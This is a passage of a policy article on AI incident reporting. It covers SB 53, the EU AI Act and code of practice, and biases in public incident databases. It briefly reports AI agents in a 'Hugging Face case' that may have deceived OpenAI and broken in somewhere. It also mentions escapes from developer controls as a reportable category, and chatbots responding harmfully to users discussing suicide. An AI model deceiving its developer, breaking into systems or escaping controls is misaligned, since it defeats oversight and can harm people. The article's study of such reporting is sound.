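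The state laws fit the Hugging Face case no better. Three of their four categories require harm that did not occur, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think that the agents may have deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke this behavior. They are less sure that the break-in demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody and cost little. They also object that a developer has to settle these questions before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help the authorities answer them.

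SB 53 may not have applied to the unreleased model chiefly responsible for the incident. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information doesn't confirm that this model exceeded that threshold. The Institute wants California to require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including unreleased ones. It also recommends reporting thefts of unreleased models, autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's controls, even if no harm results.

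These changes would give the state earlier warning of a disaster but do little for three of the people in the table. The Institute would add to the reportable incidents any death or serious injury that an AI model contributes to, if it falls within a catastrophic-risk category such as weapons, cyberattacks or other crimes by an AI. A suicide might qualify if a human would have committed a crime by encouraging it. The cases of the classmate and the person refused benefits would probably still not qualify, unless the developer considered them important to public safety or health.

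### What gets into the public databases

Because mandatory reports are few and mostly confidential, researchers rely on two public collections. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and has human editors. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses AI to classify groups of articles from a news service. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

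News coverage largely determines what enters both. Most people who submit to the AI Incident Database do so after reading an article, and just 123 named contributors made 84 percent of its 5,866 submissions. What they read therefore affects which harms the database contains, although some also search actively and translate foreign sources.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record, and pass it to someone who reports it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. The losses multiply, as they do for the protection rate. If one kind of harm passes each filter 80 percent of the time, 26 percent of cases reach the database. If another passes each filter 50 percent of the time, fewer than 2 percent do. (These rates are invented.)

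They expect the database to include sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced English speakers far more often than slow harms to poor or remote communities. In their example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalizes people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model, so the harm probably goes unrecorded. Their account is plausible, but they did not measure the bias.

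Other recent research points the same way:

| Study | What it reports about the databases |
|---|---|
| *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) | Submissions to the AI Incident Database come almost exclusively from English-language media, which may favor some harmed groups over others |
| *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) | Submitters' and reviewers' politics, gender or country may influence entries; Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6 percent of incidents |
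| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) | In 1,331 incidents involving children, slow harms such as dependency are probably undercounted, and no child's own account appears |
| *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) | Among 1,901 incidents, large companies from English-speaking countries are overrepresented |

Most of these statements describe the limits of the data but don't estimate the size of the bias. For example, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* did not record the country of each incident, so it can't show how many children from any region are missing from the data. Measuring the bias would require an independent count of harms to compare with the database.

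UNICEF Innocenti's estimate that synthetic images of children had 1.1 million victims in a year can be roughly compared with the 1,331 incidents of every kind in the three databases behind the child study. Even if all of those incidents had involved synthetic images of children, there would be more than 800 estimated victims for each entry. This isn't a true reporting rate, because one entry can cover many children, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Almost half of the estimated victims were in Brazil, where a local newspaper would report a case in Portuguese.

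The OECD monitor's entry on the 2024 audit of X shows how an entry can fail to identify the people harmed. In OECD's *X (Twitter) Fails to Remove AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes Reported as Nonconsensual Content*, software classified the audit as an incident with continuing harm, although the researchers had invented all five women in the pictures. It classified Mashable's story about the audit as an incident, but stories by The Verge and 404 Media as background information. The entry lists the people affected as "Consumers". That label fits poorly even for real victims, since a woman in a fake nude may never have used X or the tool that made the image.

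Trends in incident reports are also hard to interpret. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), reports increase when AI gets more public attention, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. So entries could fall because a harm has become too common to make the news.

Mengesha and colleagues illustrate the problem with chatbot conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm. After removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD monitor's results, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published figures to estimate how often chatbots had encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

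| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds. The estimates assume that all chatbots perform like OpenAI's. They also apply failure rates from "challenging" conversations to every conversation, which probably makes the totals too high. But the totals could be 100 times too high and the database would still contain only a tiny fraction of the cases. (Most bad responses don't lead to physical injury, so the first row counts a rarer event than the third.)

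### The case for high thresholds

Supporters of SB 53 wanted to warn governments about the gravest dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need alerts about critical incidents so that they can intervene before a catastrophe. A high reporting threshold serves that purpose if it screens out less urgent reports.

Suppose an emergency office receives five serious warnings a year. If they arrive among 50 reports, the staff can read every report carefully. If they arrive among 100,000 reports and a quick screening wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, the staff will have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms along with the five real warnings. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that a duty to report each bad conversation about suicide would have produced about 11,000 reports a day in 2025.

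Reporting also takes time that a company could spend on fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena accept that this delay matters and would require the most demanding reports only for a narrow set of events. But they argue that the present thresholds are too high even for catastrophes. A government would hear about 50 deaths without a report, and a useful warning has to come earlier, from an event that did little damage.

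The argument about false alarms is a good reason not to demand an urgent, detailed report of every harm, but it doesn't justify collecting no information about common ones. A company could report a death or a break-in within days and send totals for other harms, such as the number of complaints about sexual images, every three months. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, though their concern is the risk from advanced models rather than everyday harms. Totals would not crowd out urgent warnings, and they would reveal when 50,000 people had each suffered a small loss.

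Such totals would still depend on how hard a company looks for harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that companies' published figures reflect how much they invest in detection, so a careful company can appear more dangerous than a careless one. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, which would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting by not looking. Surveys would provide a check on the totals, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for widespread harms such as sexual deepfakes.

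### Whether victims can report and who records them

Article 73 requires companies to report incidents but gives victims no way to file an incident report themselves. Another part of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected violation of the Act, but people can be injured without any violation. The code of practice asks signatories to make reporting easier for users and other third parties by telling them about direct channels to the company or the authorities, if such channels exist.

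California and New York must both give members of the public a way to report, but it covers only critical safety incidents, so it helps few victims. A fake nude of a girl would fall outside the definition, and so would most losses of money or benefits. If the states widened the definition, the victims who reported might still be unrepresentative of all victims, as those who report fraud are.

The code of practice is the only one of the four sets of rules that explicitly requires signatories to record who was harmed. They must document "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group", to the best of their knowledge, and keep the record for at least five years. The code doesn't specify that the record must include age, sex, disability or country, so two companies could describe the same victims differently. The reports go to the authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody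 in the EU has a mandate to combine incident reports or publish them.

The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists four items for an incident report: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. None of these identifies the people harmed. California's emergency office must produce an anonymized annual report for the governor and legislature, but it can't break incidents down by group if developers don't supply that information.

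Fuller records could show which groups an AI system harms without including names, which could leak. An age range, sex, country and number of people would usually be enough. But the company may not have even this information. A nudify service, for instance, may know nothing about the woman in a customer's photo.
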